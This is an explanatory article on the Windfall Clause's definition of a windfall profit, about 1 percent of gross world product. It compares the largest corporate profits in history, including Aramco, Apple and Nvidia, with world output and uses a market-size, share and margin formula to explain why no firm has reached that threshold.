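# Windfall profits from AI and why no company has ever earned one

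## What counts as a windfall profit

In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a windfall profit is a profit by one company in a single year of at least about 1 percent of world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in that year. In 2026 this threshold is roughly $1.3 trillion. No known company has ever reached it. The idea draws attention because some economists and AI researchers think AI systems may come to do most of the work that people now do for pay, a stage they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whoever owns such systems could then collect a larger share of the world's income than any firm has before. Others expect rivals, suppliers, customers or governments to end up with most of the money.

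The definition comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. The report proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any windfall profit, well before any of them earns one. The promise needs a profit threshold to trigger it, which the report loosely sets at 1 percent of the world's total economic output.

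### Two meanings of one word

In everyday speech, and in most tax law, a windfall is a gain that nobody planned and that did not come from the firm's own effort. For example, an oil producer whose wells and costs have not changed may sell at twice last year's price because a war has cut off other producers' supply. To tax such a gain, a government has to separate the lucky part of the profit from the rest, and the obvious way is to compare the firm with its own past. The European Union's emergency levy of 2022 on oil, gas, coal and refining companies applied to taxable profit more than 20 percent above the firm's average for 2018 to 2021. Whether a company owed the levy therefore depended on how much its profit had risen, not on its size.

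O'Keefe and colleagues define windfall profits as "extremely high annual profits" before income taxes, and sometimes set the threshold at 1 percent of gross world product. Under this definition, a company could earn a windfall without any luck, by spending ten years and hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing the profit, forecasting it to investors and reaching it on schedule. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the company deserves the profit. They worry that such profits might cause extreme inequality and leave some people with skills no employer needs, through no fault of their own, and those worries apply equally to a company that earned its money fairly. Conversely, an oil producer whose annual profit jumps from $10 billion to $20 billion because of a price spike has a windfall in the tax sense, but $20 billion is less than a sixtieth of the 1 percent threshold.

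Economists tend to like taxes on gains from pure luck because the firm did nothing to bring them about, so taxing them has little effect on how the firm behaves. That argument does not apply to a profit that investors foresaw and put up money to earn.

The two meanings are sometimes mixed, even in the 2020 report, whose introduction describes the profits as "extreme and unexpectedly large". A shorter paper from the year before, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), used a third test, based on cause. It defined a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The tests for cause and size can give different answers. A breakthrough might earn its maker $300 billion a year, which is well short of 1 percent, and a merger of several giant companies might in principle cross the line with no breakthrough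 at all. Size is the more practical test because an outsider can check it against published accounts, whereas a court would need a long trial to decide whether a profit would have been impossible without a breakthrough. Ease of checking was very important to the proposal, which was meant to be a promise that people could enforce. From here on, "windfall" has the size meaning.

### Profit as a share of world output

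Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' gross domestic products in a year. Gross domestic product is the sum of value added, which is what each firm receives for its sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $5, then sales total $8. Value added is $1 plus $1 plus $3, or $5, the price of the bread. Statisticians use value added because adding up sales would count the same wheat three times.

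A firm's value added pays for wages, the replacement of worn-out equipment, interest and taxes, and the rest is profit for its owners. Because profit is part of value added, it makes sense to express a firm's profit as a percentage of GWP. A retailer that buys goods for $95 and sells them for $100 has revenue of $100 but adds $5 to the world's output, so comparing revenue with GWP makes trading firms look far larger than they are.

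O'Keefe and colleagues confuse revenue with output at one point. To show how far-fetched a profit of 10 percent of GWP would be, they assume a profit margin of 20 percent and conclude that at least half of all the revenue in the world would go to one firm. The firm's revenue would equal half of GWP, but the combined revenue of the world's firms is much larger than GWP, just as the bread chain has $8 of sales for $5 of output, so the firm's share would be less than half. Their broader point still holds. To make a profit of 1 percent of GWP, or $1.28 trillion, a company with a 20 percent margin would need sales of about $6.4 trillion, and one with a 50 percent margin would need about $2.6 trillion.

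O'Keefe and colleagues want profits measured on a consolidated basis, including the earnings of subsidiaries, so that a company cannot stay under the threshold by moving income to a sister firm. They also count profit before tax, whereas newspapers usually report net income, which is profit after tax. At the American federal rate of 21 percent, a pre-tax profit of $1.28 trillion leaves about $1 trillion in net income.

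Companies report accounting profit, which is revenue minus recorded costs such as wages, materials, interest and wear on equipment. Economic profit, which economists also call rent, further subtracts the normal return, meaning what shareholders could have earned by investing their money elsewhere at similar risk.

Two imaginary companies each make $1.28 trillion a year in profit, ignoring tax. The first has $12.8 trillion of shareholders' capital invested in factories, power stations and data centres, so it earns a 10 percent return. O'Keefe and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, take 10 percent as roughly the yearly cost of capital for internet software firms. By that standard the first company's economic profit is zero, because its owners would have earned as much from any comparable investment. The second company has used only $1 trillion of capital. A normal return on that is $100 billion,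 so the remaining $1.18 trillion is economic profit. Both companies have earned the same windfall under the 2020 definition, which counts total profit whether it comes from a vast amount of capital or an extraordinarily high return.

The Windfall Clause is concerned with how large a firm's profits are relative to the world economy, so a high rate of return is not enough to make a profit a windfall. The 2020 report describes the "capped-profit" model that OpenAI had at the time, under which the company's first investors could earn no more than one hundred times what they had put in. Someone who had invested $10 million would have reached that cap at $1 billion, which is less than a thousandth of a windfall profit.

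### One percent in dollars

In its April *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and forecast $126.3 trillion for 2026, so 1 percent came to $1.18 trillion and $1.26 trillion. The 2026 forecast has since risen above $128 trillion, according to *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) by the data-graphics site Voronoi, which draws on the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). That puts the threshold at about $1.28 trillion, close to 4 percent of the output of the United States, which Voronoi gives as $32.64 trillion.

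These totals convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes a total at purchasing-power rates, which allow for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. Its April forecast for 2026 on that basis is $222.8 trillion, one percent of which is $2.23 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest taking GWP from a body such as the World Bank and expect few disputes about the number, but a contract would have to name the conversion, because the threshold is three quarters higher at purchasing-power rates. Every percentage of GWP from here on uses market rates, since companies earn and report their profits at those rates.

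### Why the bar moves

*The Windfall Clause* ties its threshold to gross world product (GWP) rather than a fixed dollar amount because a profit that looks like a windfall today might look ordinary in a much larger economy, and because the scenarios of concern include ones in which AI makes the economy grow far faster than usual.

Even without such growth, a fixed dollar threshold would have become outdated. By the IMF's figures, 1 percent of GWP was $862 billion in 2020, when the report came out. By 2026 it had risen by almost half, partly because of inflation, and the IMF's April forecast implies $1.58 trillion for 2031. The threshold can also fall, as it did by about $23 billion between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic shrank the world economy.

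If AI doubled world output to $256 trillion, the threshold would also double, to $2.56 trillion, and a company whose profits had only kept pace with the economy would be no closer to a windfall. A company can earn one only if its profits grow as a share of world output. Whether AI produces a windfall therefore depends directly on who gets the gains, and only indirectly on how large they are.

### The brackets

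O'Keefe and colleagues set out the promised payments as a schedule of rates, much like an income tax. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The dollar amounts below assume a gross world product of $128 trillion.

| Yearly profit as a share of GWP | The same range in 2026 dollars | Part of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 percent | up to $128 billion | 0 percent |
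| 0.1 to 1 percent | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20 percent |
| 10 to 100 percent | above $12.8 trillion | 50 percent |

The paper's example is a firm with a profit of 2 percent of GWP. The firm owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent. It owes one hundredth of the next 0.9 percent, which is 0.009 percent of GWP, and a fifth of the last 1 percent, which is 0.2 percent of GWP. The total is 0.209 percent of GWP, a little more than a tenth of the profit. In 2026 dollars, the firm would give away about $268 billion of its $2.56 trillion profit and keep almost $2.3 trillion, before tax.

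A second illustration is set in 2060, when GWP is assumed to be $268 trillion (in 2010 dollars) and a firm earns $5 trillion, or just under 1.9 percent of it. The firm owes $24.12 billion from the second bracket and $464 billion from the third, for a total of $488.12 billion. The $5 trillion figure was chosen for convenience and is not a claim that such earnings are likely.

The low rate between 0.1 and 1 percent of GWP would let a firm show that it means to keep its word while the sums are still small. It is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Above 1 percent the rate rises to 20 percent, slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a firm with windfall profits bears something like a second layer of taxation. The higher rate applies only to profit above that threshold, so the total owed does not jump. A firm at exactly 1 percent of GWP owes 0.9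 percent of its profit, and a firm just above that owes practically the same. Since the firm always keeps at least half of each additional dollar, it never gains by holding its profits down, which was one aim of the schedule.

### How much weight the 1 percent can bear

"The Windfall Clause" calls profits of 1 percent of gross world product (GWP) an "indicative threshold" and presents its whole schedule as an illustration, with brackets and rates that others might want to change. It argues at some length that the schedule should be easy to check, rise with the world economy, and leave signatories able to compete with firms that have not signed, but it does not derive the 1 percent figure from any theory of markets or inequality. Nothing in economics makes a company at 1.1 percent of GWP different in kind from one at 0.9 percent. The figure does have some historical basis, since O'Keefe and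 colleagues looked for past firms above 1 percent and found none.

They also considered other measures and found market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, especially promising because managers can hardly lower it without angering shareholders. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit, because investors hoped for future profits. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a windfall has arrived, since a high market capitalisation may only mean that investors expect one.

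The 2020 report judges such a profit "unlikely, but not implausible". The 2019 paper called it optimistic to give a particular firm a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, though the chance that at least one firm will do so is higher. The authors' argument that directors of an American company may lawfully promise so large a gift rests partly on these low odds, because the company will probably never have to pay it. Both estimates were made almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, when no company yet had large sales from general-purpose AI on which to base an estimate.

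## The largest profits on record, measured against the world economy

The largest yearly profit in any company's published accounts, as a share of the world economy, is probably Saudi Aramco's in 2022. The state oil company earned a little over $300 billion before tax that year, about 0.3 percent of gross world product. That is less than a third of the minimum for a windfall profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues reached a similar result in 2020, using 2018 profits. Aramco was then the only existing company above 0.1 percent of GWP, at 0.129 percent, and Apple came second, at "approximately 0.06%". O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history above 1 percent.

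Both percentages are too low by the report's own definition of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues count profit before income tax, but their $111 billion for Aramco is an after-tax figure. Before tax, Aramco earned about $212 billion in 2018, or 0.25 percent of that year's GWP of $85.8 trillion. Apple's $59.5 billion is also an after-tax figure, and it is 0.07 percent of GWP, not 0.06. Apple's profit before tax was about $73 billion, or 0.085 percent. Using pre-tax profit doesn't change the ranking or the conclusion, but it would change how much a company that had signed the Windfall Clause owed. Under the illustrative schedule, Aramco would have owed about $250 million on its after-tax profit and about $1.26 billion on its pre-tax profit.

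The table below compares some of the largest profits from several periods with world output at the time. The World Bank's yearly series for world output starts in 1960, so the percentages for Standard Oil and General Motors are based on rough estimates and could be off by a third.

| Company and year | World output | Profit before tax, and share of GWP | Net income (after tax), and share of GWP |
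|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company, 1602–1799 | no usable figure | no usable figure | no usable figure |
| English East India Company, 1600–1874 | no usable figure | no usable figure | no usable figure |
| Standard Oil, 1906 | about $150 billion | $83 million, 0.05% | the same (no corporate income tax) |
| General Motors, 1955 | about $1.1 trillion | about $2.5 billion, 0.2% | $1.19 billion, 0.1% |
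| IBM, 1984 | about $12 trillion | $11.6 billion, 0.1% | $6.6 billion, 0.05% |
| Saudi Aramco, 2018 | $85.8 trillion | about $212 billion, 0.25% | $111 billion, 0.13% |
| Apple, 2018 | $85.8 trillion | about $73 billion, 0.085% | $59.5 billion, 0.07% |
| Saudi Aramco, 2022 | about $101 trillion | a little over $300 billion, 0.3% | $161 billion, 0.16% |
| Apple, year to September 2025 | $118.2 trillion | about $133 billion, 0.11% | $112 billion, 0.095% |
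| Alphabet, 2025 | $118.2 trillion | net income only | $132.2 billion, 0.11% |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $118.2 trillion | $141 billion, 0.12% | $120 billion, 0.10% |
| Nvidia, four quarters to October 2026 | $128 trillion | about $270 billion, 0.21% | $226 billion, 0.18% |

### The old trading companies

Popular lists of the most valuable companies in history often put the Dutch East India Company first, with an estimated market capitalisation of $7 trillion or $8 trillion in today's money. That is several times the windfall threshold, but the threshold applies to yearly profit, and a company's market capitalisation can be twenty or thirty times its yearly profit.

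The conversion into modern dollars is also doubtful. The lists usually start from a share value of 78 million guilders. A guilder in the 1630s contained about 10 grams of silver, so 78 million of them held about 780 tonnes, which would sell for a few billion dollars at recent prices. A skilled craftsman earned about 300 guilders a year, so measured by wages the sum equals 260,000 years of such work, or roughly $16 billion at $60,000 a year. The popular figure is hundreds of times larger than either estimate.

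Even at the popular exchange rate, the Dutch East India Company's payouts look modest. It had about 6.4 million guilders of share capital, and over its life it paid an average dividend of about 18 percent a year on it, or roughly 1.2 million guilders. If 78 million guilders are worth $8 trillion, each guilder is worth about $100,000 and the average yearly dividend comes to about $120 billion, less than a tenth of the 2026 threshold. Dividends are not the same as profits, and some years were much better than the average, but a year's profit would have had to be more than ten times the average dividend to reach the threshold.

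The Dutch East India Company's profits can't be calculated properly, because it kept separate books in the Netherlands and Asia, never merged them, and paid some early dividends in spices. Nobody at the time measured world output either. But the size of the Dutch economy limits how large the company's profits could have been. By the usual reconstructions, the Dutch Republic produced about 1 percent of the world's output around 1700, adjusting for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, its share was probably somewhat larger. To earn 1 percent of world output, the company would have needed a profit equal to most of what the whole country produced.

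From 1765 the English East India Company had the right to collect land taxes in Bengal, so a large part of its income came from governing a territory rather than from trade. Its surplus was closer to a government's budget surplus than to a merchant's profit. Britain's share of world output was around 3 percent in 1700 and 5 percent in 1820, so a profit of 1 percent of GWP would have equaled at least a fifth of everything Britain produced.

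### Standard Oil, General Motors and IBM

Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining until the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, earned about $83 million in 1906. The United States had no federal tax on corporate income until 1909, so the company's profit was the same before and after tax. American output in 1906 was about $30 billion. If that was a fifth of the world's, GWP was about $150 billion and Standard Oil's profit was about 0.05 percent of it. A windfall profit would have been $1.5 billion, eighteen times what the company earned.

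General Motors did better by this measure. In 1955 it became the first American company to report more than $1 billion in yearly net income, earning $1.19 billion. The corporate tax rate was 52 percent, so its pre-tax profit was about $2.5 billion. The United States accounted for about two fifths of world output in 1960, the first year of the World Bank's series. If its share was the same in 1955, American output of $426 billion implies a GWP of about $1.1 trillion, and General Motors' pre-tax profit was a little over 0.2 percent of that.

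That is about the same share as Nvidia's over the four quarters to October 2026, even though Nvidia's profit is about a hundred times larger in dollars. IBM's pre-tax profit of $11.6 billion in 1984, a dollar record for an American company at the time, was just under 0.1 percent of GWP. IBM earned more than four times as many dollars as General Motors had in 1955, but its share of the world economy was less than half as large. Companies regularly break profit records in dollars because prices and output keep rising, so a new record is weak evidence that companies are getting closer to the threshold.

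### Aramco before and after tax

Since 2017 the Saudi government has taxed Aramco's oil income at 50 percent, down from 85 percent. The government also owns almost all of Aramco's shares, so it receives most of the after-tax profit as dividends. Aramco's net income therefore depends on how the government chooses to collect the oil money. At the old rate, Aramco, the most profitable company in the world in 2018, would have kept only about $32 billion of that year's $212 billion pre-tax profit, well below Apple's net income. It would have sold the same amount of oil at the same production cost.

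Profit before tax is therefore the better measure for Aramco, though it still excludes the royalties the company pays the state on the oil it produces.

The 2022 peak was partly a windfall in the everyday sense. Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil prices, and Aramco's net income rose to $161 billion, or 0.16 percent of GWP, after about $145 billion in income tax and zakat, an Islamic levy. By 2025 net income had fallen to $92.8 billion on revenue of $445.5 billion, according to 陆 (2026), *能源企业500强排名全面下滑*, an article on the decline of energy companies in *Fortune*'s yearly ranking of the world's 500 largest companies. That is about 0.08 percent of GWP, half the 2022 share.

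### Alphabet and Nvidia overtake the oil company

Alphabet, the owner of Google, became the most profitable company in the 2026 *Fortune* ranking, displacing Aramco, which had held first place for four years. Alphabet's net income for 2025 was $132.2 billion, about 32 percent more than the year before. 陆 points out that this was more than Aramco and ExxonMobil, the two most profitable energy companies, earned together. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft ranked second to fourth, and Aramco was fifth.

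Nvidia designs the processors that most AI companies use to train and run their models, so it gains from spending on AI whichever AI company does best. Its profits have risen faster than those of any other company in the table. In the year to January 2026 it earned about $141 billion before tax and $120 billion after, based on its nine-month accounts and those for the following quarter. In the next two quarters combined, it earned nearly as much as it had in that whole year.

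The table below gives Nvidia's last four reported quarters in billions of dollars. The January and April figures come from Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator. The July figures come from its August results (Nvidia, 2026), and the October figures from its November 17 results. The adjusted figure leaves out gains on shares in other companies and a few smaller items. For the latest quarter, it comes from RTTNews' *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026).

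| Quarter ending | Operating income | Profit before tax | Net income | Adjusted net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 44.3 | 50.4 | 43.0 | 39.0 |
| April 26, 2026 | 53.5 | 69.9 | 58.3 | 45.5 |
| July 26, 2026 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 59.7 | 54.0 |
| October 25, 2026 | 77.5 | about 79 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
| Four quarters | 239 | about 270 | 226 | 203 |
| Share of 2026 GWP | 0.19% | 0.21% | 0.18% | 0.16% |

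The pre-tax figure for October is an estimate. Nvidia expects to pay between 16 and 18 percent of its profit in tax this year, and at those rates a net income of $65.3 billion implies a pre-tax profit of between $77.7 billion and $79.6 billion.

Whether Nvidia has beaten Aramco's record depends on the measure. Nvidia's net income over the four quarters in the table was $226 billion, and the first three alone matched the $161 billion Aramco earned in 2022. But the world economy has grown by about a quarter in dollars since 2022, so Nvidia's lead is much smaller as a share of GWP, at 0.18 percent against 0.16 percent. That lead disappears when gains on shares are excluded.

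The Windfall Clause uses profit before tax, and on that measure Aramco is still ahead, with about 0.3 percent of GWP in 2022 against 0.21 percent for Nvidia. Aramco leads because its tax rate is much higher. Roughly half of its pre-tax profit went to the Saudi state as income tax and zakat, while Nvidia pays about a sixth of its profit in tax.

If Nvidia were a signatory to the Clause, it would owe about $1.4 billion, or half a percent of what it earned.

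### Gains on shares

Operating income is what a company earns from its own business, before interest, tax and investment results. Nvidia's operating income grew by about a fifth in each of the last three quarters, but its net income grew by 36, then 2, then 9 percent. The difference comes mostly from Nvidia's stakes in other companies. Under American accounting rules, a company generally records a rise in the value of such stakes as income even if it has not sold them.

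These gains came to $5.5 billion in the January quarter, $15.9 billion in the April quarter (more than a fifth of pre-tax profit) and $7.8 billion in the July quarter. They appear to have been small in the October quarter, because reported and adjusted net income were close.

Nvidia's stakes in other companies rose in value from $35 billion in January 2026 to $109.7 billion by October 25, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Much of the increase is money that Nvidia put in, but if the portfolio lost a third of its value, Nvidia's pre-tax profit would fall by about $37 billion.

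Profit as the Windfall Clause defines it would include share-price gains like these, but GWP leaves them out because it counts only what the world produces in a year. A company could in principle cross the 1 percent line in a year when the stock market soared, without making or selling more. Operating income is a better guide to whether AI can produce a windfall. On that measure, Nvidia earned $239 billion over the four quarters, or 0.19 percent of GWP.

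### How far Nvidia is from the threshold

At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia earns $310 billion a year in operating income, or 0.24 percent of GWP, and $261 billion in net income, or 0.2 percent. The common estimate that Nvidia earns about a quarter of 1 percent of world output is therefore correct for operating income at this rate, but not yet for any full year. Annualized operating income would have to roughly quadruple to reach $1.28 trillion.

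Annualising a single quarter can mislead when profits are growing this fast, but Nvidia's forecast suggests that the next quarter will be similar. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion, a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent and operating expenses of about $11 billion. That implies operating income of about $82 billion, but the quarter has an extra week, so the weekly figure would be about $5.9 billion, slightly less than in the quarter just ended. The margin is falling because Nvidia is paying more for components while keeping to prices it had already agreed with customers.

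Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75 percent in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, with gross margins of 72 to 73 percent. If this year's revenue is about $424 billion, next year's would be about $740 billion. Assuming operating expenses of $50 billion, which is a guess, operating income would be close to $490 billion. That is less than 0.4 percent even of 2026 world output. It would probably be the largest share any company has earned, but Nvidia would still be well short of half a windfall profit.

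### How many companies are above 0.1 percent

In 2018 only Aramco's profits exceeded 0.1 percent of GWP. By 2025 that threshold had risen to $118.2 billion, and two companies exceeded it after tax. Alphabet did so comfortably, and Nvidia did so narrowly, with $120 billion in its year to January 2026.

At least five companies were above the line before tax. Apple earned about $133 billion and Microsoft about $124 billion in their 2025 fiscal years, both a little above it. Aramco's net income of $92.8 billion implies roughly $180 billion before tax, or 0.15 percent of GWP, because tax and zakat take nearly half of its profit. The count could be higher, since some state monopolies, such as China's tobacco company, do not publish full accounts.

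Four of the five are technology companies, and all four sell AI products or the hardware behind them. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no firm was profitable enough to owe anything under the Clause. That was true of AI developers then, though not of Aramco, but Alphabet, which develops the Gemini models, would owe at least $140 million for 2025 if it had signed.

Samsung will probably join the list when companies publish their full-year accounts for 2026. James (2026), in *Samsung chip division's single-year profits beat its past 40 years of profits*, reported in July that Samsung had passed Nvidia as the most profitable company in the world. Kim Yong-Kwan, a president in Samsung's chip division, had told staff that the unit's operating profit for 2026 would exceed everything it had earned since Samsung entered the memory business. Nvidia's latest published operating income at the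 time was $53.5 billion, for the quarter to April. A company earning more than that every quarter would make over $214 billion in a year, or about 0.17 percent of GWP. Nvidia's operating income has since risen by almost half, so it may have retaken the lead.

More companies are therefore passing 0.1 percent, but the largest share has changed much less. Before tax, it was 0.25 percent in 2018, 0.3 percent in 2022 and about 0.2 percent over the latest four quarters, unless Samsung turns out to have earned more.

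### One company against four thousand

*Global gains surge*, the consulting firm McKinsey's summary of a September 2025 article, reports the economic profit of the 4,000 largest non-financial companies by market capitalisation. Economic profit is profit beyond a normal return on capital. After adjusting for inflation, the companies' combined economic profit averaged about $1.2 trillion a year from 2020 to 2024, 50 percent more than in 2005 to 2009. A description of the accompanying chart gives a 2024 total of about $1.3 trillion in 2023 prices.

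The description, which McKinsey produced with the help of an AI tool, also gives an average of about $1.6 trillion for 2020 to 2024, while the text gives $1.2 trillion. The text is probably right. The chart shows totals a little above $1.4 trillion in 2021 and 2022 and about $1.3 trillion in the two years after, so the average could be $1.6 trillion only if 2020, the worst year of the pandemic, had by far the highest total of the five.

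McKinsey's 2024 total for the 4,000 largest companies is almost exactly the windfall threshold for 2026, but the two numbers measure different things. The threshold applies to accounting profit before tax, whereas McKinsey's total is of economic profit, which is normally calculated after tax and a charge for capital. A company with a windfall profit would therefore not necessarily earn as much as the 4,000 largest companies combined. The imaginary company with $12.8 trillion of capital, whose windfall profit was no more than a normal return, would add nothing to McKinsey's total. Aramco's profit is also smaller on McKinsey's measure than on the Windfall Clause's, partly because of the capital in its wells, pipelines and refineries.

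McKinsey's total is also a net figure. Many large companies earn less than a normal return, so their economic profit is negative and cancels out part of what the successful ones earn. If three companies have economic profits of $100 billion, $50 billion and minus $80 billion, the total is $70 billion, less than the first company earned alone. The successful companies' combined economic profit must therefore be well above $1.3 trillion, and their combined accounting profit is higher still.

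Using a method closer to McKinsey's, Nvidia's economic profit is roughly $180 billion. Its adjusted net income over the last four quarters was $203 billion, and a normal return of 10 percent on the $229 billion of shareholders' equity it reported for July is about $23 billion. The remaining $180 billion is about a seventh of the economic profit McKinsey found for all 4,000 companies in 2024, though the fraction is approximate because prices have risen and the other companies' profits have changed since then. It is far larger than Nvidia's 0.2 percent of GWP because most of the world's output goes to wages, materials, taxes and ordinary returns on capital, and economic profit is the small part that remains.

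## Why no company has come near 1 percent

Aramco at its peak and Nvidia in 2026 both earned less than a third of a windfall profit, but for different reasons. A simple formula separates them. A company's profit as a share of gross world product (GWP) is three numbers multiplied together:

profit ÷ GWP = (world spending on the product ÷ GWP) × (the company's sales ÷ world spending on the product) × (the company's profit ÷ its sales)

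A company's profit equals the size of its market, times its share of that market, times its profit margin. The formula is true by definition, because spending on the product and the company's sales cancel out. It can't predict anything, but we can use it to see which of the three numbers kept a given company's profit small.

Suppose the world spends 10 percent of GWP on some product, and one company makes a quarter of the sales and keeps 40 percent of its revenue as pre-tax profit. Its profit is then 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 1 percent of GWP. In 2026 dollars, the market is worth $12.8 trillion, and the company has $3.2 trillion in revenue and $1.28 trillion in profit.

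Each of those numbers would be very hard to reach. Ten percent of GWP is about what the world spends on health care. A company with sales of $3.2 trillion would be more than four times the size of Walmart, which had the largest revenue of any company in the year to January 2025, at $681 billion. That was about 0.6 percent of GWP, so Walmart would have missed the 1 percent threshold even if all its revenue had been profit. Its operating profit was about 4 percent of revenue.

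A company can make up for low spending on its product with a high market share and margin, but only to a point. If the world spends 3 percent of GWP on a product, a company that sells all of it needs a margin of about 33 percent to earn 1 percent of GWP. If the world spends less than 1 percent of GWP on the product, no market share or margin is high enough.

### How much revenue there is in the world

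O'Keefe and colleagues considered an extreme case in which a firm earns a profit of 10 percent of GWP at a 20 percent margin. The firm's revenue would equal half of GWP, which is less than the half of the world's revenue that they gave.

American statistics suggest how much smaller GDP is than total sales. *Gross Output by Industry* (2025), from the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis, defines gross output as mainly the sales or receipts of each industry, including sales to other industries. The Skousen Report's *Good Sign* (2026) puts it at more than $54.7 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, at an annual rate. The newsletter is by the economist Mark Skousen, who campaigns for wider use of the measure. That is about 1.7 times American GDP.

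The official figure counts only the markup that shops and wholesalers add. The Skousen Report counts their full sales instead and gets more than $66 trillion, about twice GDP. That total is closer to what companies report as revenue, since a supermarket's accounts include the whole price of the milk it sells.

No comparable total seems to exist for the world. Trade makes one harder to define because statisticians may count the same input several times as goods repeatedly cross borders, according to the OECD's *Gross output flows in global value chains*. If the world's ratio is close to the American one, a firm with revenue equal to half of GWP would have between 25 and 30 percent of all revenue.

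The scenario remains implausible after the correction. The firm would take in a quarter of the world's revenue, about eighty times Walmart's share. If it sold only to final buyers, such as households and governments, it would receive half of everything they spend.

### Oil, smartphones and AI chips

The table below applies the formula to three of the most profitable businesses of recent years, using rough market sizes. The figure for oil is world consumption multiplied by the average price of crude. The figure for smartphones assumes total sales of about $500 billion, and the one for AI chips assumes that Nvidia makes 80 percent of all sales and sells nothing but AI chips.

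| Product and company | Spending on the product, as a share of GWP | Company's share of that spending | Profit margin | Profit as a share of GWP | Profit if the company made all the sales at the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, Aramco, 2022 | 3.6% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Smartphones, Apple, 2018 | 0.6% | 33% | 27% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| AI chips, Nvidia, at the rate of August to October 2026 | 0.45% | 80% | 67% | 0.24% | 0.3% |

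Aramco's market share was too small for it to earn a windfall in 2022. The world spent enough on oil that year for one company to earn one, and Aramco's margin was already very high. But at that margin it would have needed about 56 percent of the market, and Saudi Arabia produces less than that share of the world's oil. Standard Oil's market was too small. Around 1880 it controlled about 90 percent of American refining, but the world spent very little on oil before cars became common.

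The size of the smartphone market limited Apple's profits. If Apple had sold every smartphone in the world in 2018 at its usual margin, it would have earned about 0.16 percent of GWP from them. Even if the phones had cost nothing to make, it would have earned about 0.6 percent of GWP.

The same is true of Nvidia, though its rapid profit growth makes this less obvious. Its market share and margin are already near their limits. The assumed 80 percent share matters little here, since a lower share would imply a larger market and the same revenue. At a 67 percent margin, Nvidia would need yearly sales of about $1.9 trillion to earn a windfall profit, roughly four times its sales at the latest quarter's rate. Nearly all of that growth would have to come from customers spending more on AI chips.

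The health care market is large enough for a company to earn 1 percent of GWP, but the largest health company by revenue, the American insurer UnitedHealth, earned far less in 2024. Its revenue was about $400 billion, less than 4 percent of what the world spends on health, and its operating margin was about 8 percent, so its operating profit was roughly 0.03 percent of GWP. Health care is a large category only because it combines thousands of products and services, most of which local hospitals, doctors and pharmacies provide. The same is true of food and housing.

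### Demand fills up and rivals arrive

Most products meet one need, and people stop buying once they have met it. Smartphone makers shipped nearly 1.5 billion phones a year in 2016 and 2017 and have shipped fewer than that every year since. Apple has kept its revenue up by charging more per phone, but it can't sell most people a second one.

High prices also reduce demand and attract competitors, so the three numbers in the formula are not independent. Oil in the 1980s is the clearest example. In 1980, after the Iranian revolution, the world spent about 7 percent of its output on oil, and the Saudi government collected roughly $95 billion in oil revenue, or a little over 0.8 percent of GWP. This was government revenue, not company profit, but it was closer to the threshold than any profit in a company's published accounts.

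The high oil price didn't last, because power stations switched to other fuels, drivers bought smaller cars, and oil companies found it worthwhile to drill in expensive places such as the North Sea and Alaska. Saudi Arabia tried to keep the price up by cutting its production from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 4 million in 1985, but the price collapsed in 1986.

Economists have a formula for how rivals limit margins. A company that sets its price to maximise profit will choose one at which

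(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = 1 ÷ e

where e is the percentage of its sales that the company loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. A company with a 40 percent margin by this measure has an e of 2.5. If a rival brings out a close copy, customers can switch more easily and e rises. At an e of 10, the best the company can do is a 10 percent margin. A windfall therefore needs customers who have nowhere else to go, in a market so profitable that every capable firm in the world would like to enter it.

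### Size, suppliers and staff

A company could also earn a windfall by combining profits from many markets. Ten businesses that each earned 0.1 percent of GWP would be enough. Conglomerates, which own unrelated businesses, have tried versions of this, but none has come close.

One reason is that large organisations are hard to run. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled how effort is lost at every level because each layer of managers passes on instructions imperfectly and pursues some aims of its own. If 90 percent of what senior managers intend survives each layer, a company with three layers gets 73 percent of it and one with seven gets 48 percent. At some size, a company loses more by adding another layer than it gains from being bigger. Williamson's model is very simple, and some companies do have more than a million employees, but those companies, such as Walmart and Amazon,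 tend to have thin margins.

Even a company with no rivals has to share its gains with anyone it can't replace. Suppose a machine sells for $100, and the maker pays $30 for everything except one part that only one supplier can provide. That leaves $70 for the maker and the supplier to divide. If both would get nothing without a deal, there's no obvious reason for the maker to get more than half. Something like this is happening to Nvidia. Its margin is falling as it pays more for components, while Samsung's chip division, which makes memory, is having the most profitable year in its history.

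Employees with rare skills can bargain in the same way. At the investment bank Goldman Sachs, pay equals close to a third of revenue. Governments can also take a share through taxes, ownership or competition law.

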